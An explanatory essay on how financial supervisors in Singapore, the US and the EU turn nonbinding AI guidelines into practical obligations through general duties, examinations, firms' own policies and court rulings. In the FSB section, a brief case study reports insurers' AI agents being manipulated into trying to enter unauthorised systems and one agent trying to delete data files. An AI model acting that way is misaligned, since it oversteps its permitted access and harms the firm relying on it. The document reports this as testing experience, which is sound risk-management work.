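# How nonbinding AI guidelines become enforceable through financial supervisors' general duties

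## Guidelines, supervisors and general duties

Financial supervisors are public authorities that license, examine and can sanction banks, insurers and securities firms. Few of them have written binding rules about artificial intelligence. Most instead publish guidelines, which set out principles or recommended practices. Breaching a guideline is not in itself a breach of law. Supervisors then judge firms under older duties that do not mention any technology, such as the duties to keep adequate controls, treat customers fairly and govern the business properly. A guideline can become binding in practice this way, meaning that a firm cannot safely ignore it even though no law requires the firm to follow it.

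### Between the licence and the fine

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) oversees the country's whole financial sector. Its *Tenets of Effective Regulation* distinguishes regulation from supervision. Regulation means making and applying legally enforceable rules, while supervision means monitoring and assessing a firm's risks, finances, governance and controls, compliance and business conduct. AI guidelines get most of their force from supervision.

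In US banking, examiners read a bank's files, interview its staff, test its controls and write down the problems they find. A formal finding, called a matter requiring attention (MRA), tells the bank to correct a deficiency but is not an enforcement order. The examiners also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, management, liquidity and other areas, and a poor rating can raise its deposit-insurance premiums or hold up an acquisition. The bank answers a finding with a plan and dates, and the examiners come back to check. If the bank acts too slowly or the problem is serious enough, the agency can issue an order, fine the bank or bar individuals from the industry.

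A finding need not rest on a breach of law. In 2018 banking trade groups petitioned the US agencies to confine findings to violations of a statute, regulation or order, including demonstrably "unsafe or unsound" practices, the statutory ground for acting against an imprudent bank. The agencies refused because, according to the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), they wanted examiners to catch weak practices before they led to violations or losses.

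Supervisors also differ in what they look for. Prudential supervisors check whether a firm is financially sound and well controlled, and conduct supervisors check how it treats customers and markets. The United Kingdom gives the two jobs to separate authorities, while MAS does both. A single AI system can worry both kinds of supervisor. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, gives an example in an annex to its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A retail lender has a new machine-learning model that performs somewhat better than its old one but combines hundreds of features in ways that nobody can fully explain.

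A prudential supervisor will be concerned that the lender cannot tell whether the model is conceptually sound. The lender responds by setting higher performance standards, monitoring the model closely and running the old one alongside it. Because a conduct supervisor will be concerned about possible discrimination, the lender's compliance staff also review the inputs and drop some that look harmless but correlate with protected characteristics.

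### Which instruments bind

Supervisors set out their expectations in a hierarchy of instruments, and only the higher-ranking ones are binding. MAS has published its own classification, which the compliance site AML-CFT reproduces, and the Federal Reserve made much the same distinction in its 2021 rule.

| Rung | Singapore | United States | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Acts, such as the Banking Act | Acts of Congress | Yes |
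| Rule | Subsidiary legislation; notices to a class of firms | Regulations | Yes |
| Order to one firm | Directives | Final agency orders | Yes, on that firm |
| Guideline | Guidelines | Supervisory guidance: interagency statements, bulletins, advisories, FAQs | No |
| Letter or speech | Circulars | Officials' speeches | No |

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues codes as well as guidelines. Codes lack the force of law, but MAS can privately reprimand or publicly censure a firm that breaches one. Breaching a guideline is not a crime and carries no civil penalty, but how well a firm observes the guidelines can affect MAS's overall risk assessment of that firm. The law firm Baker McKenzie interprets the guidelines on outsourcing, technology risk and business continuity this way in *Consequences of regulatory breach*. Those guidelines already covered banks' software before MAS issued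 guidelines on AI. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* reported the AI guidelines in October 2026.

US agencies have been unusually explicit about the limits of guidance. In 2018 the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, and four other agencies stated that guidance lacks the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action based on it. The Federal Reserve made this statement a rule in 2021 and clarified that it also applies to matters requiring attention (MRAs), so an examiner may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance. The rule was still in the federal code in June 2026, under the heading *Use of supervisory guidance*. But an examiner may cite guidance, in writing, as an example of sound practice. The Federal Reserve also noted that it can use its statutory powers without any guidance, so a bank could face criticism over an AI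 system even if no agency had published anything about it.

A document's name also does not settle its legal status. Congress authorised the US agencies to set safety and soundness standards "by regulation or guideline", and the agencies issued their Interagency Guidelines after public notice and comment. The Federal Reserve lists these guidelines as a source of law that can support a finding, even though their name makes them sound voluntary.

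Speeches have the least formal authority. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch* (2026). Such a speech binds neither banks nor examiners. But a supervisory expectation is only what the supervisor intends to look for when judging whether firms meet their duties, and a bank can learn that from a speech.

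### Three families of general duty

General duties are broadly worded but binding, so they supply the legal force that guidelines lack. Three kinds of general duty matter for AI.

Internal control duties require a firm to know its risks and control them. The Interagency Guidelines call for internal controls and information systems "appropriate to the size of the institution" and to "the nature, scope and risk of its activities". A bank that uses an untested model to set credit limits has a control problem, whatever the type of model. Supervisors call this model risk, meaning the risk of loss or bad decisions from a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. Internal control duties also cover third-party risk, which a firm takes on by relying on an outside supplier and for which it remains responsible.

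Duties of fair conduct protect customers and markets. Under Principle 6 of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, a firm must "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly", although a more demanding duty has applied instead to most retail business since 2023. A lender's use of a model can breach such a duty even if the model predicts defaults well.

Governance duties make a board answerable for the business, and in some countries they also apply to named individuals. A senior manager at a UK bank must "take reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business "is controlled effectively". A manager who cannot say who approved an AI system, or what would make the bank switch it off, will struggle to show that their steps were reasonable.

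All three wordings are old-fashioned and vague. Nobody can work out from "appropriate" or "fairly" how much testing a credit model needs, so the examiner and the bank both need something more specific to argue from, and a published AI guideline is the obvious choice.

### Why most authorities chose guidance

The fullest account of this choice comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with supervisors. At the end of 2024, its paper *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues) reviewed AI policies, with particular attention to newer guidance from Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found the same themes almost everywhere: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Financial regulation already broadly covered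 these themes through its requirements on governance, risk management and consumer protection. Some authorities had therefore issued only high-level principles, others had explained how existing rules apply to AI, and only a few had written AI-specific regulations.

The authors write that the overlap "may be the reason" for the shortage of AI rules. This is an inference from the documents, but other evidence is consistent with it. Crisanto and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which most respondents had no plans for new regulations on AI in finance. They also note that financial authorities generally try to stay technology-neutral, which means regulating the risk rather than the tool. Another obstacle is that financial regulation has no globally accepted definition of AI, and a broad one can include basic statistical models that firms have used for many years.

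Supervisors probably also choose guidelines for convenience, though they seldom say so. US agencies can issue a general statement of policy without the notice-and-comment process that a binding regulation normally requires. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gives better reasons for using such statements. The Federal Reserve quotes it as saying that they are generally superior to binding rules "for dealing with conditions of uncertainty", and that they help firms by making agency decisions more predictable.

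Predictability is the weak point of the argument, however. Crisanto and colleagues also relay a finding by the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, that some banks had held back from AI because they were unsure what supervisors expected on accountability, fairness and explainability. Those banks evidently needed more guidance than old duties and high-level principles gave them. Crisanto and colleagues wrote that supervisors might have to clarify, revise or add to what they had on governance, staff expertise, model risk, data, new kinds of firm and outside suppliers, but they did not conclude that every authority needs an AI rulebook. They observed that a handful of large technology companies dominate the supply of cloud and AI services, which strengthens the case for overseeing those companies directly. Some jurisdictions had started to do so, but most still left it to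 each financial firm to manage the risk.

In October 2025 the FSB reported that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the vulnerabilities that AI creates, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026, and the FSB published its own list of recommended practices for consultation a month later.

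### The FSB's menu of 12 practices

The FSB calls its list a "menu". It wrote each item as a plain description of what firms do, with no "must" and no "should". The practices fall into three groups:

- Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole organisation. The board aligns AI with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk; the firm assigns clear responsibilities, brings AI into its risk management, and adapts as the technology changes.
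- Practices 5 to 10 follow a single use of AI through its life. The firm assesses how material and risky the use is, selects a suitable model, governs the data, understands how far it can explain the outputs, tests and monitors performance, and keeps human oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy.
- Practices 11 and 12 cover cyber and technology risk and the use of outside AI suppliers.

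A small firm with a low-risk use can modify the practices or apply only the relevant ones, while the FSB suggests more robust versions for large, interconnected firms and for critical functions.

The FSB says in the document that it does not intend the practices as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. Under its charter, its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. Firms that follow the practices must still comply with local law. Even so, in the same document the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices.

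Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) said the practices were likely to influence supervision and advised firms to consider benchmarking themselves against them. Linklaters thought supervisors might, over time, use them as a yardstick for firms' compliance with existing obligations. These are predictions by law firms that sell compliance advice, but such advice can help make the predictions come true. If enough banks benchmark against the practices because their counsel suggested it, an examiner will find it easier to ask the remaining banks why they have not.

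The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of AI's benefits and risks, and welcomed its recognition that failing to adopt AI can itself create risks (GFMA, 2026). The final version of the FSB's menu appeared on 15 October 2026, still with 12 voluntary practices. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB had added material on documentation, transparency, suppliers and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In one case study, a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. An insurer that deployed such an agent untested would have trouble meeting its ordinary duty of internal control, and an examiner could criticise it on that basis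 with little or no reference to the FSB's list.

### Frontier models and their developers' promises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A frontier safety commitment is a developer's public promise about testing, safeguards, capability thresholds or halting development or release. A group of developers made such promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. As with financial guidelines, breaking one of these promises is not in itself a breach of law. But more importantly, financial supervisors license the banks and insurers that use the models and generally have no such power over the companies that build them.

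When it opened the consultation, the FSB (2026) stated that it had not developed its practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help firms respond. In August its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 about those risks in the *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026).

Practice 12, on suppliers, connects banks' risk management with AI developers' documentation. A bank that buys access to a model has to find out what it is buying. The FSB's suggested sources include model and system cards, in which developers describe a model's functions, errors and limitations. The FSB concedes that these cards are generally not tailored to finance and may lack the information a bank needs to integrate the model safely. A bank that cannot get enough information can test more, confine the model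 to low-risk work, add human checks, or ask the supplier for warranties and indemnities. If none of these measures brings the risk within the bank's limits, the bank may decide not to use the model.

A developer's voluntary disclosures can end up in the file that a bank shows its examiner. Whether this gives the developer's safety promises any force depends on how a voluntary text becomes an obligation for the bank, and how much of that obligation the bank can pass on to a supplier that the bank's supervisor does not license.

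## The steps from voluntary guideline to obligation

A nonbinding guideline can come to bind a firm in four ways. A supervisor can use it to interpret what a general duty requires, or cite it as evidence of what prudent firms do. A supervisor can also assess how well the firm observes the guideline, and respond to poor observance with a worse rating, closer scrutiny or a demand for extra capital. Finally, the firm can adopt the guideline into its own policy, and examiners then judge the firm by that policy.

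In this invented example, a US bank uses AI to score personal loan applications. High scorers get their loans automatically, but a credit officer must confirm each refusal before the bank sends the letter. Last quarter, three officers handled 9,000 refusals and reversed four. They spent an average of 11 seconds on each, or less than ten minutes a day per officer. The bank's supervisor has published a guideline, also invented, advising banks to "keep meaningful human oversight" of AI.

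### Interpretation

The bank's duty to keep appropriate internal controls does not mention AI or human reviewers. The supervisor therefore reads the duty alongside the guideline and derives a more specific requirement that a bank refusing credit based on a machine's score have someone who can spot and reverse wrong refusals. If the supervisor is right, the duty always required this, and the guideline added nothing to the law.

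However, "meaningful" is hardly clearer than "appropriate", so supervisors go into more detail. Under the Singapore guidelines of October 2026, for example, firms' human oversight should allow for decision fatigue and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output, according to a commentary on Mondaq. An average of 11 seconds looks poor by that standard. Firms should also document when staff intervene.

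A supervisor can't enforce a guideline by interpretation when the guideline goes further than the wording of the duty can support. A duty to keep appropriate controls plausibly requires some check on automated refusals, but showing that the check must be human is much harder. Suppose the bank replaced its three officers with a second model and proved that the model caught more wrong refusals. The bank would be ignoring the guideline, but it would have a good case that its controls were appropriate. The courts would ultimately decide how far a supervisor could press its own reading against such a case.

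### Evidence

A supervisor can also treat a guideline as evidence of industry practice. If well-run banks test their reviewers and log the results, the supervisor can ask a bank that does neither why it thinks its own arrangement is good enough. The supervisor can ask this without claiming that the law requires logs.

The US Treasury has published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which contains 230 control objectives. A public-private body of more than 100 financial institutions and government agencies developed it. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Propose Audit-Ready Controls to Govern AI*, a bank with an AI loan-approval system would use the framework to record who owns the model, what bias tests the bank has run, how it tracks performance and what staff should do about an unexpected output. The framework creates no new legal obligations, but the law firm ZwillGen expects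 it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, expects regulators to ask for logs as well as a policy.

With so many participants, a bank can't easily dismiss the objectives as one official's opinion. But banks that helped write the 230 objectives might not meet them, and some objectives may describe what banks hope to do in a few years. The objectives are weak evidence unless someone can show that comparable banks already follow the practice. A small lender can also fairly object that the practices of a giant bank with hundreds of risk staff prove little about how a small lender should run its business.

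### Assessment

A supervisor can give a bank a poor assessment without finding a breach of law or pointing to an established industry practice. An examiner who thinks the bank's human oversight is weak can take that into account when rating its management. The bank may then face more frequent examinations, in addition to the usual consequences of a poor rating. In Singapore, a supervisor dissatisfied with a firm's observance of guidelines may also require it to take additional measures, according to Baker McKenzie. Under the Basel Committee's standards, supervisors can ask a bank with weak risk management to hold more capital than the minimum.

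The US ban on criticising "non-compliance" with guidance mostly affects how examiners word a finding. They can write that a bank has not shown that its officers would catch a wrongful refusal, instead of writing that it fails to follow the guideline on human oversight. The bank has to do much the same work to answer either criticism.

Assessment fails when the weakness is too small to affect the rating. Examiners also judge capital, liquidity and other factors, so one badly supervised loan product may not change their view of the bank. A bank with no plans to merge or open branches also has less to lose from a poor rating than one in the middle of an acquisition. Because US ratings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often weak oversight of AI has lowered a bank's rating.

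### Adoption

Banks can write the strictest version of the obligation themselves. After the guideline comes out, the hypothetical bank's compliance department adds a line to the credit manual: "A qualified officer will review every refusal and record the reasons." The examiner can now compare the manual with the logs without relying on the guideline. If officers recorded reasons for only 200 of the 9,000 refusals, they did not follow the control in most cases. Departing from its own manual does not by itself mean the bank has broken the law, but the bank will struggle to argue that a control is adequate when its staff ignore it.

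A guideline can also become stricter when a bank bases its manual on a press summary. When Singapore issued its AI guidelines, Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that firms could tailor their approach to their own risks and introduce it in phases. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) described the same guidelines as expectations that firms "must meet" by 7 October 2027. But according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the provisions on controls over an AI system's life cycle, which include human oversight, do not start until October 2028. A compliance officer who relied on the Compliance Week article could impose a stricter obligation on the bank a year early.

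A bank can avoid being held to its own written commitments by writing nothing down, or by promising only "oversight where appropriate". The examiner then has to argue from the general duty and the guideline again. This gives banks an awkward incentive to promise little, because a bank that promises a lot and delivers most of it is easier to criticise than one that promised very little.

### From a question to an order

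At the next examination, the examiner asks how the bank knows that its credit officers would notice a wrong refusal. The bank hands over the manual and the logs. Four reversals in 9,000 could mean that the model is very good or that the officers are not really checking its decisions, and the bank has never run a test to tell which. A 2026 letter to Singapore's Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, argued more generally that a human in the loop is not by itself a sufficient control.

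The examiner issues a matter requiring attention that identifies the ineffective review of refusals as a weakness in internal control and mentions the guideline as an example of sound practice. The bank responds with a plan. Each month it will mix 50 fictitious applications that deserve approval into the refusals and count how many the officers catch. It will also limit each officer's daily caseload and suspend the AI system if the officers miss more than ten of the 50.

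Six months later the examiners return and find that the bank never ran the tests. The agency can now start proceedings for an order, but it needs a legal ground other than the guideline, such as a breach of a regulation or an unsafe or unsound practice.

The bank has a legal duty to keep adequate controls at all six steps, and the law requires more of it at only two of them.

| Step | Does the law compel the bank? | What does refusal cost? |
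|---|---|---|
| Supervisor publishes the guideline | No | Harder questions at the next examination |
| Bank writes the guideline into its manual | No | The examiner finds no policy on AI oversight |
| Examiner asks for logs and interviews | Yes | Legal sanctions |
| Examiner issues a finding | No; a finding is not an order | A worse rating, closer scrutiny, delayed approvals |
| Bank offers a remediation plan | No, unless a statute or an order requires one | A greater chance of an order |
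| Agency issues a final order | Yes | Fines and other sanctions |

### Why banks comply anyway

Most of the pressure on the invented bank is practical. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) gives the fullest account of how such pressure works. Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017 in a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and he used no fixed list of questions. He began with well-connected contacts and asked them for more names. About a quarter of the interviewees worked for agencies, nearly half for industry, and most of the rest for NGOs and unions. Of the 100 who did not work for an agency, 58 had previously done so.

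The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, but nearly half the interviewees were experts on two agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. Experts on the banking agencies made up between 4% and 11% of the total, or roughly 5 to 15 people. That sample is large enough to explain how guidance comes to bind a bank, but too small to estimate how often this happens.

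Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance and that agencies are sometimes inflexible about it. The pressure varied mainly with how Congress had set up the regulatory scheme and seldom came from officials acting in bad faith.

Banks feel pressure to follow guidance partly because they deal with the same agency repeatedly. One agency or another examines a typical bank about once a year, and the biggest banks have examiners on site all year round. Because the rules are too complicated for any bank to obey all of them all the time, every bank wants its examiners to treat a slip as an honest mistake. Following guidance helps to earn the examiners' trust. A former senior Federal Reserve official who had advised banks told Parrillo that a bank should never answer an examiner with "it was only guidance". Another interviewee recalled an examiner who criticised a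 bank by citing an article he had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank decided not to fight.

Banks consider how much a business line is worth when deciding whether to antagonise a regulator over it. A policy researcher who used to work in consumer finance said that $10 million or $20 million would not justify doing so, but $100 million might.

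Banks face added pressure because they need permission to merge or open branches, and trouble with one agency can hold up permission from another. One interviewee described a bank in dispute with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large banks' treatment of consumers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, would not let that bank grow until it settled.

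The threat of delay can be enough to make a company follow nonbinding guidance. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a former EPA official said that they have to do whatever the certifying office says. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its permit has more room to object, because it can keep operating under the old permit while the agency decides. A bank waiting for merger approval is more like the carmaker, because it cannot complete the merger until the approval comes.

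Compliance officers apply this pressure inside the bank. US companies began building compliance programmes after federal sentencing guidelines encouraged them to in 1991, and some large firms have since hired hundreds or even thousands of compliance staff at a time, many of whom are not lawyers. The former Federal Reserve official said they "don't care" whether a policy comes from guidance or a rule. They add it to the bank's procedures because leaving it out would invite scrutiny. Parrillo argues that their training and career incentives favour good relations with the agency, though he concedes there is little public data on how much authority they have.

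Fines seem to matter less. The former consumer-finance employee said that they were "not material" to banks in most cases. Few firms seem to comply because they expect judges to side with the agency. Scores of interviewees discussed reasons for following guidance, but only four mentioned judicial deference. Bank employees also worry about their own careers, which can suffer if an agency starts an enforcement action and the bank drops a product they developed.

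If Parrillo is right about the causes, firms will probably pay less attention to guidance from agencies that rarely visit them and whose approval they don't need. His interviews support this. The US workplace-safety agency has so few inspectors that it could visit each employer only about once a century. A former official of the agency said that the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all".

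The contrast also appears within finance. The CFPB examines about 150 large banks but also has jurisdiction over more than 15,000 other firms, such as payday lenders and debt collectors, many of which it never examines. A former official said that these nonbanks often "hope the agency will never find them". Mortgage servicers are a closer comparison because two agencies issue guidance to them. According to a former CFPB official, servicers paid more attention to the CFPB, which can examine them, than to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts mainly by bringing cases. A nonbank lender that bought the invented bank's credit software would probably feel much less pressure to keep meaningful human oversight.

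The FTC's experience also shows the limits of guidance as evidence. David Vladeck, who ran its consumer-protection bureau, said the agency could usually win cases only against firms that fell below a norm the industry already accepted, and that it generally needed a binding rule to raise that norm.

Parrillo studied only US agencies, and the evidence from other countries is thinner, but there are signs of similar pressure in Singapore. In its response to draft guidelines on third-party risk, the Asian securities industry's trade body, ASIFMA (2026), wrote of firms being "compliant with the Guidelines" so that the supervisor "need not take action", which suggests that it sees the guidelines as more than voluntary advice.

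### Rule-making without the procedure

Guidance is easy to issue, which is also the main objection to it. Parrillo acknowledges in *Challenges Agencies Face in Communicating by Guidance* that if firms feel obliged to follow a nonbinding text, a US agency can change their behaviour while avoiding notice, comment and judicial review. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more bluntly in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* that guidance lets agencies bind the public without adequate notice or public input.

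The hypothetical bank has reason to object, because nobody asked whether a second model might do the job better than three tired officers. But it is unlikely to sue a supervisor whose goodwill it needs. Guidance can also hurt people outside the bank. The former consumer-finance employee told Parrillo that many projects to improve poor people's access to financial services are too small to be worth a dispute with a regulator. Guidance meant to reduce banks' risk can therefore block these projects.

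Critics often accuse agencies of deliberately making guidance binding in practice. Robert Anthony, whose 1992 article still shapes the US debate, argued that agencies often intended to bind firms while pretending otherwise. Parrillo thinks this charge is misplaced. Senior officials usually know that firms will follow what they publish, and if that knowledge counted as improper intent, many agencies could never issue guidance. *Understanding and Addressing Controversies About Agency Guidance* (2018), an article in The Regulatory Review on the same study, attributes the problem to institutional behaviour "that nobody fully intends". On this account, most officials are not acting in bad faith, but a bank faces the same pressure to comply whether or not they intend it.

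A better defence of guidance is that broad duties need explaining and firms want to know what their supervisor thinks. Without a guideline, the bank would still have to keep appropriate controls, but it might learn what that meant only when an examiner criticised it. A former drug regulator told Parrillo that companies should be grateful to learn what the agency will not accept before they spend $100 million on a study. In Singapore, ASIFMA asked the supervisor to clarify another set of guidelines so that firms could scale their efforts to their size and risks more systematically. Firms also want to be treated like their competitors. Eric Schaeffer, a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA, said that industry "does not want discretion" but a level playing field.

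The demand for predictability justifies publishing guidelines, but not skipping consultation. Supervisors can choose to consult on a nonbinding text. Singapore did so in November 2025, according to the announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). In its reply, ASIFMA argued that oversight should depend on context, use and impact, and that the guidelines should align with the supervisor's existing ones. The final guidelines came out 11 months after the draft.

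If the final guideline still does not suit a bank after consultation, the bank needs a supervisor who is willing to make exceptions. Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", in which an agency explains each exception in writing and then applies it to similar cases. This takes a lot of work, because officials have to investigate every request and busy senior staff often have to approve it. Competitors also complain about the exception or ask for one of their own, so the wish for consistency that makes firms want guidance also makes agencies rigid in applying it. Bank supervisors face a further difficulty because their examination findings are confidential, and other banks cannot rely on an exception they have not heard about.

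Sometimes an agency refuses exceptions only because its officials are convinced that the guideline is right. Parrillo considers this the most troubling kind of inflexibility, because an agency that won't consider alternatives ought to make a regulation. If the invented bank's supervisor would accept only a human reviewer, however well the second model performed, it should propose a rule requiring one and let the bank argue against it.

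## What courts let supervisors do with guidance

Parrillo recommends that agencies write a proper rule, and courts sometimes require them to. Courts have also refused to hear challenges to guidance because it isn't binding, which leaves them nothing to overturn. A bank that objects to an AI guideline must therefore either show that the guideline has legal force despite its disclaimer, or wait for the supervisor to make a formal decision and challenge that.

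### Guidance that works as a rule

A much-cited US test comes from *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national agencies. The case concerned air-pollution permits, which states issue to factories and power stations. The EPA can block a permit by objecting within 45 days.

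A 1992 EPA regulation required states to write "periodic monitoring" into a permit if the underlying emission standard had no periodic testing. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that went beyond the regulation by requiring states to review whether the testing in existing standards was good enough, and to add more if it was not. Power companies and trade groups for the chemical and oil industries sued.

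The EPA replied that the court could not review the guidance because it was not binding, and pointed to a closing paragraph that described the document as guidance only. The judges called that paragraph boilerplate and wrote of the rest, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." They wrote that a document is binding in practice if headquarters expects field staff to follow it, if the agency treats it like a regulation or bases enforcement on it, or if companies are led to believe that their permits depend on it. State officials were already citing the guidance to demand continuous smoke monitors where the standard required only a trained observer.

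The companies still had to show that the guidance was unlawful. They succeeded because the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 regulation without following the required rule-making procedure. A single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a state that demanded monthly instead of yearly tests would plainly be adding an obligation. The court set aside the whole document.

A bank could make the first half of this argument more easily than the second. Suppose an agency's head office told US examiners to write up every lender that had no human reviewing loan refusals made by AI. The lender would have good evidence that the guideline was binding in practice. But it would also have to show that human review goes beyond "appropriate" internal controls. That would be harder than in the EPA case, where the regulation had a fairly definite meaning, because the vaguer a duty is,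 the harder it is to prove that guidance has added to it. Even if the lender won, the agency could propose the same requirement as a regulation.

Agencies can avoid legal challenges to their guidance by leaving real choices open. The D.C. Circuit (2020) dismissed a case about EPA guidance on air permits because the document fixed no rights or obligations and had no direct legal consequences. An AI guideline that only suggested human review, and that examiners treated as a suggestion, would probably get the same treatment. Borderline cases are harder to predict, and the D.C. Circuit (2019) acknowledged that courts and commentators had not found a predictable way to tell binding rules from guidance. Guidance can also count as a rule for the purposes of congressional review, as the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2017 about guidance on leveraged lending.

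### The limits US bank supervisors set themselves

The banking agencies' 2021 rules address part of this problem. The trade groups that petitioned for them wanted to bind future agency leaders as well as current ones. The Federal Reserve made its policy on guidance binding on itself. The OCC (2021), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC adopted parallel rules.

Besides banning criticism for "non-compliance" with guidance, the Federal Reserve said it would limit numerical thresholds in guidance and make clear that any it did use were only examples. Criticisms must also identify specific practices or conditions that could cause harm or a breach of law. If an AI guideline suggested retesting credit models every six months, an examiner could not criticize a bank just because it retested every nine, but would have to explain what might go wrong in the extra three months.

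One commenter asked the agencies to treat the examples in guidance as a safe harbour, so that examiners could not criticise a bank that followed them. The Federal Reserve refused because examples are general and examiners have to consider each bank's circumstances. A bank could therefore follow every recommendation in an AI guideline and still receive a finding.

Critics on the other side thought the rule would weaken supervision. One doubted that "human beings" could tell a criticism based on guidance from one that merely refers to it. The Federal Reserve insisted the distinction was clear, but a bank would find it hard to prove that an examiner had based a criticism on guidance if the examiner had worded it carefully.

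The Federal Reserve said the power to criticise practices that break no law comes from "visitation", an old legal term for general oversight of a corporation. It cited a 2009 Supreme Court decision that distinguishes visitation from law enforcement. One commenter disputed this, and the agencies have since revisited the standard for criticism in a 2026 rule on unsafe or unsound practices.

### Who decides what an open duty means

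For 40 years, US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring-fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not clearly require these companies to pay for them. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's expertise and consistency, but they may not defer to its reading just because the text is unclear.

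The end of *Chevron* deference helps a bank that disputes how an agency interprets a law, but probably less than the headlines suggested. *Chevron* did not normally cover policy statements and other informal guidance. The Supreme Court also recognized that some statutes give agencies discretion, including through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under those statutes, judges check that the agency stayed within that discretion and reasoned properly.

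Many financial duties use this kind of language. For example, Congress let the banking agencies set internal-control standards by guideline, so an agency could argue that Congress had left the details to it. The argument is weaker for "unsafe or unsound practice", because a court could treat what that phrase means as an ordinary legal question. Judges would then decide whether using an unexplainable credit model was unsafe, and they would consider the agency's AI guideline as one source of expert opinion.

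*Loper Bright* also did not settle how judges should treat an agency's reading of its own regulations. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, judges may still defer to that reading, but only if the regulation remains genuinely ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The reading must also be official, carefully considered and based on the agency's expertise, so judges would be unlikely to defer to a hurried FAQ about AI.

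### Comply or explain in the European Union

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, writes guidelines for national supervisors and the banks they oversee. Its founding regulation requires both to "make every effort to comply". Each national supervisor must confirm within two months of a new guideline that it complies or intends to comply, or explain why not. Banks have to report on their compliance only if the guideline requires it.

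French banks tested this system in court. In 2016 the EBA issued guidelines on how banks should design, test and monitor retail products. The French supervisor, the ACPR, announced in September 2017 that it complied and that the guidelines applied to the firms it supervised. Two months later the French Banking Federation asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the announcement, arguing that the EBA had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which answered in July 2021.

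In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that nobody can bring a direct action to annul European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines, because they have no binding legal effect. The EBA has only "a power to exhort and to persuade". But a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether a guideline is valid, and EU law does not stop a trade association from raising the issue on its members' behalf.

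The judges then applied strict review to a text they had just described as nonbinding. They reasoned that EBA guidelines can lead national supervisors to press banks to make significant changes, and that supervisors may consider a bank's compliance when they examine it. National courts must also take the guidelines into account. *Review of Non-Binding Legal Acts (EBA Guidelines)*, a commentary in the European Business Law Review, describes the court's reasoning as paradoxical. The reasoning is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a text with this much influence needs some check even if it creates no duties.

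The Court upheld the guidelines, although its adviser, the Advocate General, had thought that the EBA lacked the power to issue them. The judges found that the guidelines fell within the framework set by EU law, according to Agence Europe's *Court interprets scope of European Banking Authority's powers*. The Conseil d'État had pointed out that, mortgages aside, none of the laws the EBA cited had any provision on the governance of retail banking products. But one of those laws did require "robust governance arrangements" and "adequate internal control mechanisms".

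An EBA guideline on AI could rest on the same wording, even though the law does not mention AI. A guideline about testing credit models or assigning responsibility for them would be fairly safe. If the EBA told banks to choose models that use less electricity, it would have more trouble linking the advice to a bank's internal controls.

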